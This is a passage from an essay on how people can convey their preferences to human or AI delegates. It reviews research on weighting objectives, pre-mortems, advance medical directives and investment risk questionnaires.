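These studies measured weights, but splitting can also change what people choose, at least when they are gambling. *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk* (Guhling and Römeis, 2026) reports an online experiment with real payoffs in which people chose a gamble about 19.5 percentage points more often when a possible outcome favoring it was split in two.

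Checklists that help people remember their objectives could also distort the weights people give them. A travel checklist with separate items for layovers, sleep, time in the air and arrival time, but only one for price, could lead the principal to give most of the weight to time. A form could reduce this problem by having the principal weight "price" and "time" first, then divide each weight among the items under it.

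### Inferring weights from choices

A form can show the principal some flights and work out the weight from their picks, instead of asking for it directly. Suppose they would pay $1,100 for a 30-hour flight rather than $900 for a 40-hour one, but would not pay $1,300 for the shorter flight. They then value an hour at $20 or more, but less than $40. These two answers settle the choice between A and B, because the whole range is above $18.75.

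Inferred weights are somewhat less prone to both biases. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that people neglected ranges less when the researchers estimated weights by regression from judgments than when people stated the ratios directly. Weber and colleagues found that weights derived from judgments of whole options were somewhat less affected by splitting. Both studies still found some bias in the inferred weights.

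Older research on experts seems to make a stronger case. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which 80 psychology students predicted other students' first-year grades from ten pieces of information, such as test scores and personality ratings. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. When the researchers replaced each judge with a weighted sum fitted to that judge's predictions, the average correlation rose to 0.50. Because a formula applies the same weights every time, it removes the variation that mood and context cause in a person's judgment.

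But Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, also tried formulas with random weights, keeping only the direction of each variable (higher test scores count in a student's favor, for example), and these averaged 0.51. So the judges' own weights were no better than random ones, and all of the gain came from consistency. An AI agent that applies a principal's stated weights consistently would get the same gain.

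Inferring weights can also introduce bias. Conjoint analysis, a family of methods that estimates weights from people's reactions to whole options, tends to give an attribute more weight when the researcher shows more levels of it. Adding two intermediate levels can affect the estimated weight about as much as tripling the attribute's range. A form that shows six fares but only two journey times could therefore exaggerate how much the principal cares about price.

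Yılmaz and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons between a rating exercise and a simpler form. They asked 282 people who had had some cancer other than lung cancer to imagine choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for an early lung tumor. One group rated 12 pairs of imaginary treatments, another ranked six features by importance, and a third did neither. Only the rating group made choices that fitted their values more often than the third group did. However, the researchers devised their measure of fit after collecting the data, and they inferred the most important feature from the ratings for the rating group but took it from a ranking for the others. Some of the rating group's advantage may therefore come from better measurement of people's values rather than better choices. Better measurement would still help a delegate, who has to choose based on it, and the same question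 now arises for AI agents that can work from either a written prompt or sample choices.

### Whether equal weights are good enough

If people are this bad at stating weights, a delegate might do as well by ignoring those weights. Dawes is the usual source for this idea. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual results for three outcomes.

| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights, tested on new cases |
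|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time, and twice they beat weights fitted to real data by regression. Dawes argues that people are good at knowing which variables matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. Dawes and Corrigan wrote that all one needs is to know which variables to look at and how to add them.

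This works because a weighted sum often changes little when its weights change. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes adds that the variables must not be negatively correlated. If the correlation between X and Y is −0.5, the correlation between the sums drops to 0.50, and at −0.8 it drops to zero.

That condition tends to fail for the choices people delegate. Good students often have both high grades and high test scores, but cheap flights are often slow. Once the agent has discarded every flight that is both slower and more expensive than some other flight, any remaining flight that is faster than another also costs more, so the choice among them depends on the weights.

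Serving a principal also differs from predicting grades, because two travelers can want different flights and both be right, whereas all the judges in Dawes's examples were trying to predict the same facts. Equal weights on the original flight ranges value everyone's time at $33 an hour. That gives the right answer for any principal who values an hour at more than $18.75, but the wrong one for a student who values it at $10. Equal weights also need ranges, as other weights do. Dawes calls it nonsensical to add test scores and grades without first putting them on a common scale.

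Equal weights can still help when principals disagree. In the 1970s, officials and activists in Denver were arguing over which bullet the police should use. When two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what they cared about, the policymakers named stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each criterion. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones and found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the one in use and was less likely to injure people. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

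The ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost identical, so the "equal" weights in effect put about two-thirds of the total on avoiding harm. This is another case of the splitting problem, though nobody seems to have objected. The method may have helped mainly by separating what the policymakers wanted from what the experts knew. All but eight bullets were worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and harm, so any set of positive weights would have picked one of those eight.

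### When explaining a preference changes it

A form that asks people to break a preference into parts could change the preference, as counting may have done in two studies of couples' happiness. The studies tested Dawes's most famous formula, which predicts how happy a couple is by subtracting how often they argue from how often they make love. In one study, people rated their happiness before they started counting, and the formula's correlation with their ratings was 0.40. In the other, they rated it afterward, and the correlation was 0.81; one woman decided to get divorced after seeing her tally. Dawes thinks the order may explain the difference, though the samples were tiny. Harford (2026), who retells the story in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, advises asking about the relationship first and counting second.

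In Wilson and Schooler's experiments on jams and college courses, students who explained or itemized their preferences agreed less with expert opinion. The results suggest two ways that spelling out preferences can go wrong. Analyzing reasons can draw people's attention to criteria that are poor guides to what they will like, and evaluating every attribute of every option can make the options all seem about equally good. The second effect is a particular concern for a form that asks for many ratings, since the delegate needs to know which differences are large.

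Wilson and colleagues raise the objection that people who have analyzed their reasons may simply be better informed than before. In their follow-up, which did not rely on experts, students chose a poster to take home. Those who had first analyzed their reasons were less satisfied with their poster three weeks later, apparently because they had chosen based on whatever was easiest to put into words. This result is more troubling for forms than the jam study because the standard is the students' own later opinion. But it comes from some of the same researchers, and a poster is mostly a matter of taste. Putting a practical constraint into words, such as needing to be in Denver by noon, is unlikely to mislead a traveler.

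### Randomized trials in medicine

Medicine has tested these exercises more than any other field, mostly as part of patient decision aids. A decision aid is a booklet, video or website that explains a choice, sets out the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out which matter most to them. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions.

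In the 21 trials that measured it, patients with a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that fitted their values as patients who received usual care (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). If 30 out of 100 patients did so under usual care, about 52 would with an aid. The reviewers rate this evidence as moderate certainty, meaning that the aids probably help but better trials could change the estimate noticeably. They are more certain that the aids increase knowledge, by about 12 points out of 100, and make people feel surer of their personal values.

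They also found high-certainty evidence, from 22 trials, that decision aids make no difference to how much people regret their decision. This counts against the worry that reflecting on reasons generally leaves people worse off. But one would hope that choices that fit people's values better would lead to less regret. Regret may take a long time to appear, or it may depend more on how the treatment turned out than on how the patient chose it.

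A decision aid also gives patients information about their options, and most of this improvement could come from that information. Witteman and colleagues included only trials that tested a values exercise separately from the rest of the aid, so the 4-point drop they found in choices that conflict with people's values comes from the exercise alone. The two results are not directly comparable, because one is a ratio and the other a difference, and the Cochrane measure also requires the patient to be informed. Still, they suggest that a form that only collects values will improve decisions much less than a full decision aid.

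The exercises also reduced decisional conflict, which is how uncertain, uninformed or unsupported people feel about a choice, by 0.20 standard deviations in 14 trials. Witteman and colleagues rate their data as moderate in quality, and their main results rely heavily on hypothetical choices by fairly similar groups of people.

The strong results for exercises that feed people's ratings into a model may be partly circular. The model shows people which option fits the values they have just entered, so a patient who simply follows the advice counts as having chosen in line with their values, even if they entered the wrong ones. Wrong entries are plausible, because trials comparing these exercises found that different exercises made different features look the most important. Delegation makes the measure fully circular, because an AI agent that applies the principal's weights without error will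 always choose in line with them, whether or not they describe what the principal wants.

An exercise also can't do much when people's choices already match their values. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making*, a separate review, found only one trial that measured whether choices matched values. In it, 94.2% of the women who used the aid made choices consistent with their values, compared with 92.7% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

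The format of an elicitation exercise may matter more than whether people do one at all. In Witteman's own experiments with hypothetical colon cancer, people's choices came closer to their values when they divided a fixed budget of points among the features, but not when they rated the importance of each feature on its own scale. Separate scales let people rate everything as important, just as a traveler might mark price, speed and comfort all as "essential" on a form. People have to give something up when they divide a fixed budget, but the agent still can't work out how many dollars an hour is worth to them unless the form also shows what range each point covers.

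## Whether imagining failure in advance improves a plan

A principal who cannot say what an hour of travel time is worth may still be able to describe a disastrous trip. The pre-mortem builds on this ability. Before a plan goes ahead, the people responsible for it imagine that it has failed and explain why. In experiments, the exercise fairly consistently makes people less confident in a plan. The evidence that it helps them name more risks is weaker, and only one small experiment suggests that the plan then works out better.

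### How a pre-mortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a version for teams:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, and they keep going until the list is complete.
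5. The project manager goes through the list later, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain what went wrong, rather than listing what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary review. Looking back on an event that hasn't happened yet is called prospective hindsight.

Klein's main argument for the method is that it makes dissent safe. In one session, about software for military planners, a man who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. This benefit mostly disappears when a principal fills in a form alone, because there is no boss or colleague to contradict.

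In another of Klein's cases, the pre-mortem turned up a missing constraint, which is closer to what a form needs to elicit. An executive explained a research project's imaginary failure by saying that the team had run out of time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned a time limit in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

Written pre-mortems already exist. MITRE's *Premortem Tool* (2018), a worksheet from a nonprofit that does research for the US government, has boxes for questions such as "What incorrect assumptions did we make?" It also has two sentences for the team to complete, one about what it must do to avoid failure and one about what would count as a win even if it did nothing else. The answers are close to a constraint and a main objective. *How will the Rural Transitions Nurse Program fail?*, by Gilmartin, Lippman and colleagues, describes a written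 pre-mortem at five US veterans' facilities, which was meant to find obstacles to a new program, not to test whether finding them helped.

On a travel form, the field might read, "The trip is over and it was a disaster. What happened?"

| The principal's answer | What the agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| "My flight was late and I missed the meeting" | Leave at least four hours between landing and the meeting |
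| "The meeting moved and I couldn't change my ticket" | Buy only changeable fares |
| "I arrived too tired to think" | Prefer shorter journeys, but at what price? |

Someone has to turn each imagined failure into an instruction. In a MITRE blog post, McDermott (2023) tells facilitators to push for reasons more specific than "budget, time, or management", then give everyone two minutes to write down what they can do to make a fiasco less likely. A form could do the same with a second box for these actions.

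The last row of the table shows a limit of the method. The delegate can learn from a story about failure what to avoid, but not how much to give up to avoid it. A principal who has just imagined missing a meeting might demand an eight-hour margin and rule out every sensible flight. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used pre-mortems in government, warn that participants can use them to water down a plan, and that a very low-risk plan may have little upside.

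### Where the 30% figure comes from

People who recommend pre-mortems often say that prospective hindsight makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The number comes from a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, the only research Klein cites. He writes that they found a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes."

Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment measured something narrower. Mitchell and colleagues varied whether people imagined that an event had certainly happened or considered that it might happen. Certainty led people to give about 30% more reasons. The researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons, and the extra ones could have been trivial or wrong, so the experiment does not support Klein's word "correctly."

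Later authors have repeated the claim in various forms. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) drops "correctly" but still describes a 30% gain in ability. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* describes a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. That wording would make the pre-mortem a forecasting method, but the original experiment did not test forecasting.

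The experiment suggests that people will probably write longer answers to a form worded as "this failed" than to one worded as "what could go wrong?"

### Lower confidence

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic under one of five conditions. These included doing a pre-mortem, critiquing the plan, listing its pros and cons, and listing only its cons. According to Collins, confidence in the plan fell about twice as much after a pre-mortem as after either kind of list.

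The cons-only group is the most informative comparison because it was also looking for faults. Confidence fell further in the pre-mortem group, which suggests that treating failure as certain has an effect beyond thinking negatively. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group, perhaps only because it had fallen furthest.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar drop in *Premortem*, where 53 students considered a university's plan for handling a security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. Those who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task (a large effect of 0.81 standard deviations). In a second experiment with 43 students, confidence fell by similar amounts whether people did the pre-mortem alone or in a group. This is mildly encouraging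 for a form that one person fills in, but an experiment that small could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. These studies measured confidence before and after the exercise but did not compare it with how the plans turned out, so they cannot show whether the students' confidence became more accurate. On a delegation form, extra doubt could lead the principal to check the agent's purchases before they go through, including purchases that are fine.

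### More risks named

The best evidence that a pre-mortem finds risks worth knowing about is an experiment with professionals. According to Collins, Gallop and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to find risks in, and recommend changes to, a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse.

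A panel of senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real case, so the panel could also check the lists against serious problems that the original planners had missed, and the pre-mortem teams caught more of those problems.

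This goes well beyond counting reasons, because the panel had a historical record to compare against. But the 101 people formed only about 20 teams, and part of the gain may have come from team members being more willing to disagree with each other, which doesn't apply to a principal working alone.

The pre-mortem's advantage is also less clear when it is compared with asking people to consider the worst-case scenario, as experiments at Michigan Technological University did. When 72 people each assessed their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced no significant difference in the number of reasons or solutions, although the answers fell into different categories. When 82 people assessed a complex plan that was new to them, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. Asking "what is the worst that could happen?" on a form may therefore work nearly as well, at least when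 people already know the plan.

### Better results

Only one of these experiments had people carry out their plans after a pre-mortem. *Premortem light* (2016) reports on 48 officer cadets at Michigan Tech (52 by a later count), who worked through six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made significantly fewer errors. They took no longer to complete the course.

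This is a real gain in performance for almost no extra effort, and each team served as its own comparison. But the 48 people worked in small teams, so the sample was perhaps a dozen teams, and the cadets knew when they were using the new method. They also carried out their own plans, so a cadet who had imagined slipping off a beam could be careful on it without writing anything down, whereas a delegate has only the information the principal puts on the form.

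It is also unclear whether people need to imagine a failure to get this benefit. In a randomized trial by Evain and colleagues, summarized in *Systematic review of the characteristics of brief team interventions to clarify roles*, pairs of trainees in anesthesia and intensive care spent four minutes planning before a simulated emergency. They discussed two questions, what they could expect and how they would organize themselves. Their clinical performance scores were 5 points (11%) higher (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 9.6 points). Neither question mentioned failure, so part of the apparent benefit of pre-mortems may come from stopping to think ahead.

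The largest studies are less favorable. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then imagined a bad result and gave at least two reasons for it. Others did the same for a good result or one that could go either way, or were not asked to imagine a result. Everyone could then try to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing their prediction.

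The pre-mortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but people who did it were no more likely to act to improve their results. They were more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less likely to mention their own skill or effort. The findings don't cover whether predictions became more accurate, but people who change nothing after the exercise are unlikely to get better results from it.

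Blaming outside causes might be less of a problem on a delegation form. "It snowed in Chicago" is a poor answer from someone trying to improve their own habits, but an agent can use it to avoid a winter connection in Chicago. But a principal who blames the snow may be overlooking a fault in their own instructions, such as approving a ticket that couldn't be changed.

### When an AI model imagines the failure

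An AI agent could run the pre-mortem on its own plan without taking any of the principal's time. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does something similar in *PreFlect*. It drafts a plan, looks for likely errors and revises the plan before starting work. If it gets stuck later, it makes a new plan and checks that one too. They tested it with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools.

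| Version of the agent | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No added reflection | 76 | 46.06% |
| Reflects after failing (Reflexion, an earlier method) | 82 | 49.70% |
| Checks plans in advance, without a list of past errors | 83 | 50.30% |
| Checks plans in advance with the list, but cannot replan midway | 85 | 51.52% |
| Full version | 96 | 58.18% |

The list of past errors came from other tasks that the agent had solved on some attempts and failed on others. A model compared those attempts, and the researchers pruned the results by hand to three types of error: not checking an answer against every condition in the request, choosing the wrong tool, and reading sources too superficially. Without the list, the agent solved just one more task by checking plans in advance than by reflecting after a failure. Most of the gain came from combining experience of real failures with the freedom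 to change course, and imagining failure contributed little by itself. The full version cost about 18% more to run than the basic agent.

A form could use this idea by including a short list of things that commonly go wrong with similar requests. Like a checklist of objectives, the list should probably come after the open question, so that it doesn't narrow what the principal thinks of.

A different kind of test supports having a model imagine harms specifically. *InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had models list the harms an answer could do, work through the consequences, and then write an answer that avoids them. On harmful requests about medicine, law and finance, the small open model Qwen-3-8B averaged 3.12 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered this to 2.91, a general safety instruction to 2.39, and listing harms first to 2.02. The comparison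 with ordinary reasoning suggests that the benefit comes from thinking about failure, not just from thinking longer. But these scores measure harmfulness, which is much easier to predict than what would disappoint a particular traveler.

More deliberation also doesn't always make agents better planners. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that, on puzzles needing 2 to 30 actions, no prompting strategy or agent design reliably helped across four models. The most expensive ones cost up to 20 to 30 times as much without raising average success. Agents failed most often by attempting impossible actions, so the paper recommends using a separate program to block them.

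People who talk through their doubts with a model may come away more confident. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and forecast better. The study did not test pre-mortems, and a model told to assume failure might have the opposite effect.

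An agent's own pre-mortem is also limited by what the agent knows. About 65% of the errors that PreFlect flagged in its plans were failures to check an answer against every stated condition. Such checks could help when agents ignore instructions, but they cannot reveal a condition the principal never stated. For example, an agent planning a trip to meet a client can foresee a missed connection, but it won't know that the client has already threatened to leave unless the principal tells it.

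## What medical directives and investment questionnaires tell a delegate

Researchers in medicine and finance have checked whether human delegates who receive a form decide as the principal would. An advance directive records which treatments a patient would want if they became too ill to speak. The person who decides for them, usually a relative, is called a surrogate or proxy. An investment questionnaire asks about a client's circumstances and attitude to risk, and an adviser or computer program uses the answers to choose a portfolio. In the main studies of both, the answers made less difference to the delegate than one might expect.

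### How well surrogates guess without a form

Researchers cannot ask an unconscious patient what they want, so they test surrogates on hypothetical cases. A patient says whether they would want, for example, a ventilator after a stroke that left them in a coma, and their surrogate separately predicts the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review by Shalowitz and colleagues of 16 such studies, with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 predictions. Surrogates predicted 68% of the answers correctly (95% confidence interval 63 to 72). Bravo, Arcand and colleagues (2012) note in *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* that surrogates did better on questions about the patient's current health (79%) than on questions about dementia (58%).

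A match rate of 68% may show less knowledge of the patient than it seems to. If 70% of patients would refuse a ventilator in some scenario, a surrogate who always predicts "no" will be right 70% of the time. Many researchers therefore report kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each answered independently at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* (Sampaio Martins, Sousa and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial at a Portuguese hospital in which patients and caregivers in one group agreed 97% of the time about whether the patient should get effective pain relief. Almost everyone says yes to pain relief,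 so kappa was 0, and most delegates would learn nothing new from a field for it.

### Adding a written directive

*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto et al., 2001) reports the most direct test of whether a directive improves on a surrogate's guesses. The study recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogate each had chosen. Of the surrogates, 62% were spouses and 29% were children. Each surrogate predicted whether the patient would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in nine illness scenarios.

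The researchers randomly assigned the pairs to five groups. Surrogates in the control group made their predictions without a directive, while those in the other four first reviewed a directive the patient had completed. Two of these four groups used a directive based on illness scenarios, and two used one based on the patient's values. For each type, surrogates in one group only read the directive, while those in the other also discussed it with the patient.

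None of the four groups was significantly more accurate than the control group, for any illness or any treatment. The surrogates made their predictions after reviewing the document, so forgetting cannot explain this. Recording general values instead of specific instructions did not help either. With about 80 pairs in each group, the trial could have missed a small gain, but a large one should have appeared in at least one comparison.

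The discussions did improve the surrogate's comfort and perceived understanding among pairs in which the patient had never completed a directive.

Bravo and colleagues argue that it was premature to dismiss discussion on this evidence. Patients had one brief session, in which they filled in a form in front of the surrogate and explained their choices, whether or not they had thought about their goals beforehand. Bravo's team designed a stronger intervention. A trained facilitator visited each patient and surrogate at home twice, told them how well the surrogate's predictions had matched the patient's answers, and helped the patient explain their wishes. The pairs also attended a group session about a guide for writing preferences down.

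That did not work much better. *Promoting advance care planning among community-based older adults* reports results for 235 older adults. By the end, 80% of those offered this help had put their wishes in writing, but their surrogates' accuracy improved no more than the control group's, except among pairs who had disagreed strongly at the start. The exception is plausible because those pairs had the most to learn, but it comes from only part of the sample.

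A written record may do more for a delegate who knows the principal less well. Bravo and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Pearlman and colleagues, in which 184 veterans received either a 52-page planning workbook with half an hour of counseling or a standard eight-page booklet. Clinicians predicted treatment preferences more accurately for the workbook group than for the booklet group, but relatives did not. The clinicians could see the patients' records and were prompted to discuss planning with them, while nobody arranged for the relatives to take part. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of how much delegates already knew from the effect of how much they heard during the trial.

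### What guided conversations change

Some trials of longer conversations have succeeded. *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis* (Song, Manatunga and colleagues, 2024) enrolled 426 pairs of patients and surrogates at US dialysis clinics. Under usual care, a social worker spent about ten minutes giving new patients written information on directives and answering questions. At the other clinics, a trained nurse or social worker met each pair together, usually for an hour, and followed a guide with set questions about the illness, the patient's goals and their concerns. Most of these pairs returned for a short second session.

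Two weeks later, the patient and surrogate each chose between delaying death, comfort, and "I am not sure" for two scenarios, a severe complication and advanced dementia. A pair counted as agreeing only if their answers matched in both scenarios and neither person was unsure. In the conversation group, 61.0% of pairs agreed, compared with 50.3% under usual care.

The true effect may be somewhat different, because about a fifth of the conversation pairs had no two-week result, compared with 4% of the others. Agreement also rose under usual care, from 39.0% to 50.3%, perhaps because answering the questions once had prompted people to talk at home. Surrogates' confidence started at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, when only about four pairs in ten agreed, and hardly changed.

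Two other trials found larger gains. Barrio-Cantalejo and colleagues compared a Spanish directive form with two nurse-led sessions and found that only the sessions helped much. In Wisconsin, a structured interview for patients with heart failure or kidney disease greatly improved surrogates' understanding of the patients' goals.

| Trial | What happened before the test | What surrogates had to know | Result |
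|---|---|---|---|
| Ditto and colleagues, 401 pairs | Surrogate read a directive, with or without a brief discussion | Choices about four treatments in nine illnesses | No significant gain |
| Barrio-Cantalejo and colleagues, 171 pairs | Two sessions with a nurse, including discussion of medical scenarios | Answers to a questionnaire on life-sustaining treatment | 84.5% accurate, against 50.3% and 58.3% in the other two groups |
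| Wisconsin interview, 313 pairs | Facilitator helped the patient record goals for four situations | Goals in four situations, and how much latitude the surrogate had | Kappa of 0.61 to 0.78, against 0.07 to 0.28 |
| Sampaio Martins and colleagues, 58 pairs | A doctor led a 40- to 50-minute discussion of the patient's directive | Twelve yes-or-no answers on the directive | Agreement rose on eight answers, against three in the control group; no significant difference |
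| Song and colleagues, 426 pairs | One-hour conversation, usually with a short follow-up | A broad goal in two scenarios | 61.0% of pairs agreed, against 50.3% |

The successful conversations were longer than those in Ditto's trial, and trained facilitators led them, but the tests also differed. Knowing whether someone would put comfort ahead of a longer life is easier than predicting which of four treatments they would accept in each of nine illnesses. In Wisconsin, the interview and the test covered the same kinds of situation, so surrogates could do well by remembering what the patient had said. An AI agent with the interview notes would pass that test easily, but applying the patient's goals to a situation nobody had discussed would be harder.

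Better understanding also has to affect the treatment patients receive. Respecting Choices, a program that trains people to lead such interviews, reports on 110 patients who died during a study of its method. Care matched the patient's initial choices in 46 of 62 cases with the interview (74%) and 30 of 48 without it (62%). With so few patients, this difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the patients also kept making their own decisions to the end, so the result provides little evidence about delegation.

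### Whether instructions written in advance still apply

Sudore and Fried (2010), in *Redefining the “Planning” in Advance Care Planning*, argue that getting patients to decide in advance is the wrong goal. Healthy people often say they would refuse aggressive treatment if they became disabled, then accept it once they are, because they have adapted to a life they could not imagine. Others who first wanted aggressive treatment later prefer comfort. These changes also weaken the surrogate studies, since a surrogate who matched the patient's answers perfectly would only have predicted what the patient said while well.

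Sudore and Fried also describe instructions that fail because the patient had a different situation in mind. A patient with lung cancer might refuse a ventilator, then have an attack of heart failure that a few days on a ventilator could treat. Broader statements do not solve the problem. A wish to "maintain dignity" fits almost any decision, so it does not help a surrogate choose whether to send someone with dementia back to the hospital for another course of antibiotics.

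Even a clearly worded instruction may depend on a vague condition. *Translation of patients' advance directives in intensive care units* reports on 477 patients who died in intensive care at a German university hospital. Only 13% had directives, and clinicians set half of those aside because they judged that the patient did not meet the condition stated in the document. A later review of the records found that 89% of the patients with directives had met it. The patients had stated a preference but had not settled who would decide whether it applied, or how.

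Sudore and Fried propose that patients and surrogates prepare to make decisions with doctors when the time comes. The patient chooses a surrogate, talks about which outcomes they hope for or fear, and returns to the subject as their health changes. The patient also decides how much leeway to give the surrogate. For example, a doctor might ask what should happen if caring for the patient at home becomes too hard for the family, and which decisions, if any, the surrogate must never change. A written directive can still be part of this, but only as one piece of information.

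Defenders of directives reply that the documents do influence care. *Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death* (2010) examined 3,746 deaths of Americans aged 60 or over. Of these people, 42.5% had needed a treatment decision, 70.3% of that group could not make it themselves, and 67.6% of those who could not had a directive. So about a fifth of the people who died had needed someone else to decide for them and had a directive. I.M. Matters (2010), a publication for American internists, reports that 97.1% of people who had asked for comfort care got it, as did 83% of those who had asked for limited care. Only half of those who wanted all possible care got it, but there were just ten of them.

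Care usually matched the document in these figures, but the document may not have been the reason. Among people who had not asked for all possible care, only 7.1% received it, so a surrogate without a directive might often have chosen limited treatment anyway. The data also came from people answering on behalf of patients who had died, and knowing what the patient wanted may have affected how they remembered the care.

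Other defenders accept that ordinary directives work badly and want better ones. *Too Soon to Give Up?* (Levi and Green, 2010) describes a computer program that turns a person's values and goals into a directive. Sarbey, in an essay for a bioethics forum, argues for improving advance planning and giving surrogates more support. But three doctors wrote in a leading medical journal that advance planning does not improve care at the end of life, according to BioEdge's *Advance care directives often don’t work, says doctors*. Torke (2025), introducing a new trial, writes that high-quality evidence is still needed on whether planning leads to care that matches people's preferences.

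### How answers about risk become a portfolio

An investment questionnaire is unusual among delegation forms because its purpose is to capture a tradeoff. Stocks offer higher expected returns than safe assets, but their value swings more. In a standard model of investment, the best share of a portfolio to hold in stocks is:

w = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

Here μ − r is the extra yearly return expected from stocks, σ is their volatility, and γ is how strongly the client dislikes risk. If stocks return 6 percentage points more than safe assets and have a volatility of 18%, a client with a γ of 3 should hold about 62% in stocks, and one with a γ of 5 about 37%.

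People don't know their own γ, so questionnaires try to estimate it indirectly. A typical form might ask when the client needs the money, how steady their income is, how much investing they have done, and what they would do if their portfolio fell by 20%. Each answer earns points, and the total places the client in a category such as "cautious," "balanced" or "growth," each with its own model portfolio.

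As with flights, good scores can make up for a failed constraint. Suppose each of those four answers earns 1 to 5 points. A client who needs the money in two years gets 1 point for that answer, but can earn 15 more for a steady income, long experience and calm nerves. A client who won't need it for 30 years might also score 16 with middling answers to the other questions. Both would get the same portfolio, although a market crash could ruin the first client's plans and barely affect the second's. A firm can avoid this by scoring willingness and ability to take risk separately and using the lower score.

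A human adviser can notice the two-year deadline and ignore the total. An automated adviser, or robo-adviser, applies whatever rule its designers wrote, buys the matching funds and adjusts the holdings as prices move. Clients who give the same answers get the same portfolio, but any mistake in the rule affects every client it applies to.

### Whose preferences the portfolio reflects

In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) studied how human advisers use information about their clients. They had records from four large Canadian financial institutions covering more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients, including each client's risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income, occupation and financial knowledge.

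On average, the least risk-tolerant clients held about 40% of their portfolios in risky assets and the most tolerant about 80%. But all the recorded client characteristics together explained only 12% of the variation in how much risk people took. The adviser's identity alone explained 22%, and adding it to the client characteristics raised the total to 30%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile for risk to one at the 75th changed the risky share by 20 percentage points, half the gap between the least and most tolerant clients.

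Cautious people may choose cautious advisers, but that cannot explain the whole pattern. The researchers looked at clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died, retired or resigned. Those clients' portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients typically held and toward what the new adviser's clients held.

In an earlier working paper, Foerster and colleagues (2014) also looked at advisers who kept their own investments at the firm. The risk these advisers took with their own money predicted their clients' risk-taking better than anything else in the data, even after accounting for the clients' characteristics. The advisers seem to have believed in what they were selling, but a portfolio that suits an adviser may not suit a client who is about to retire.

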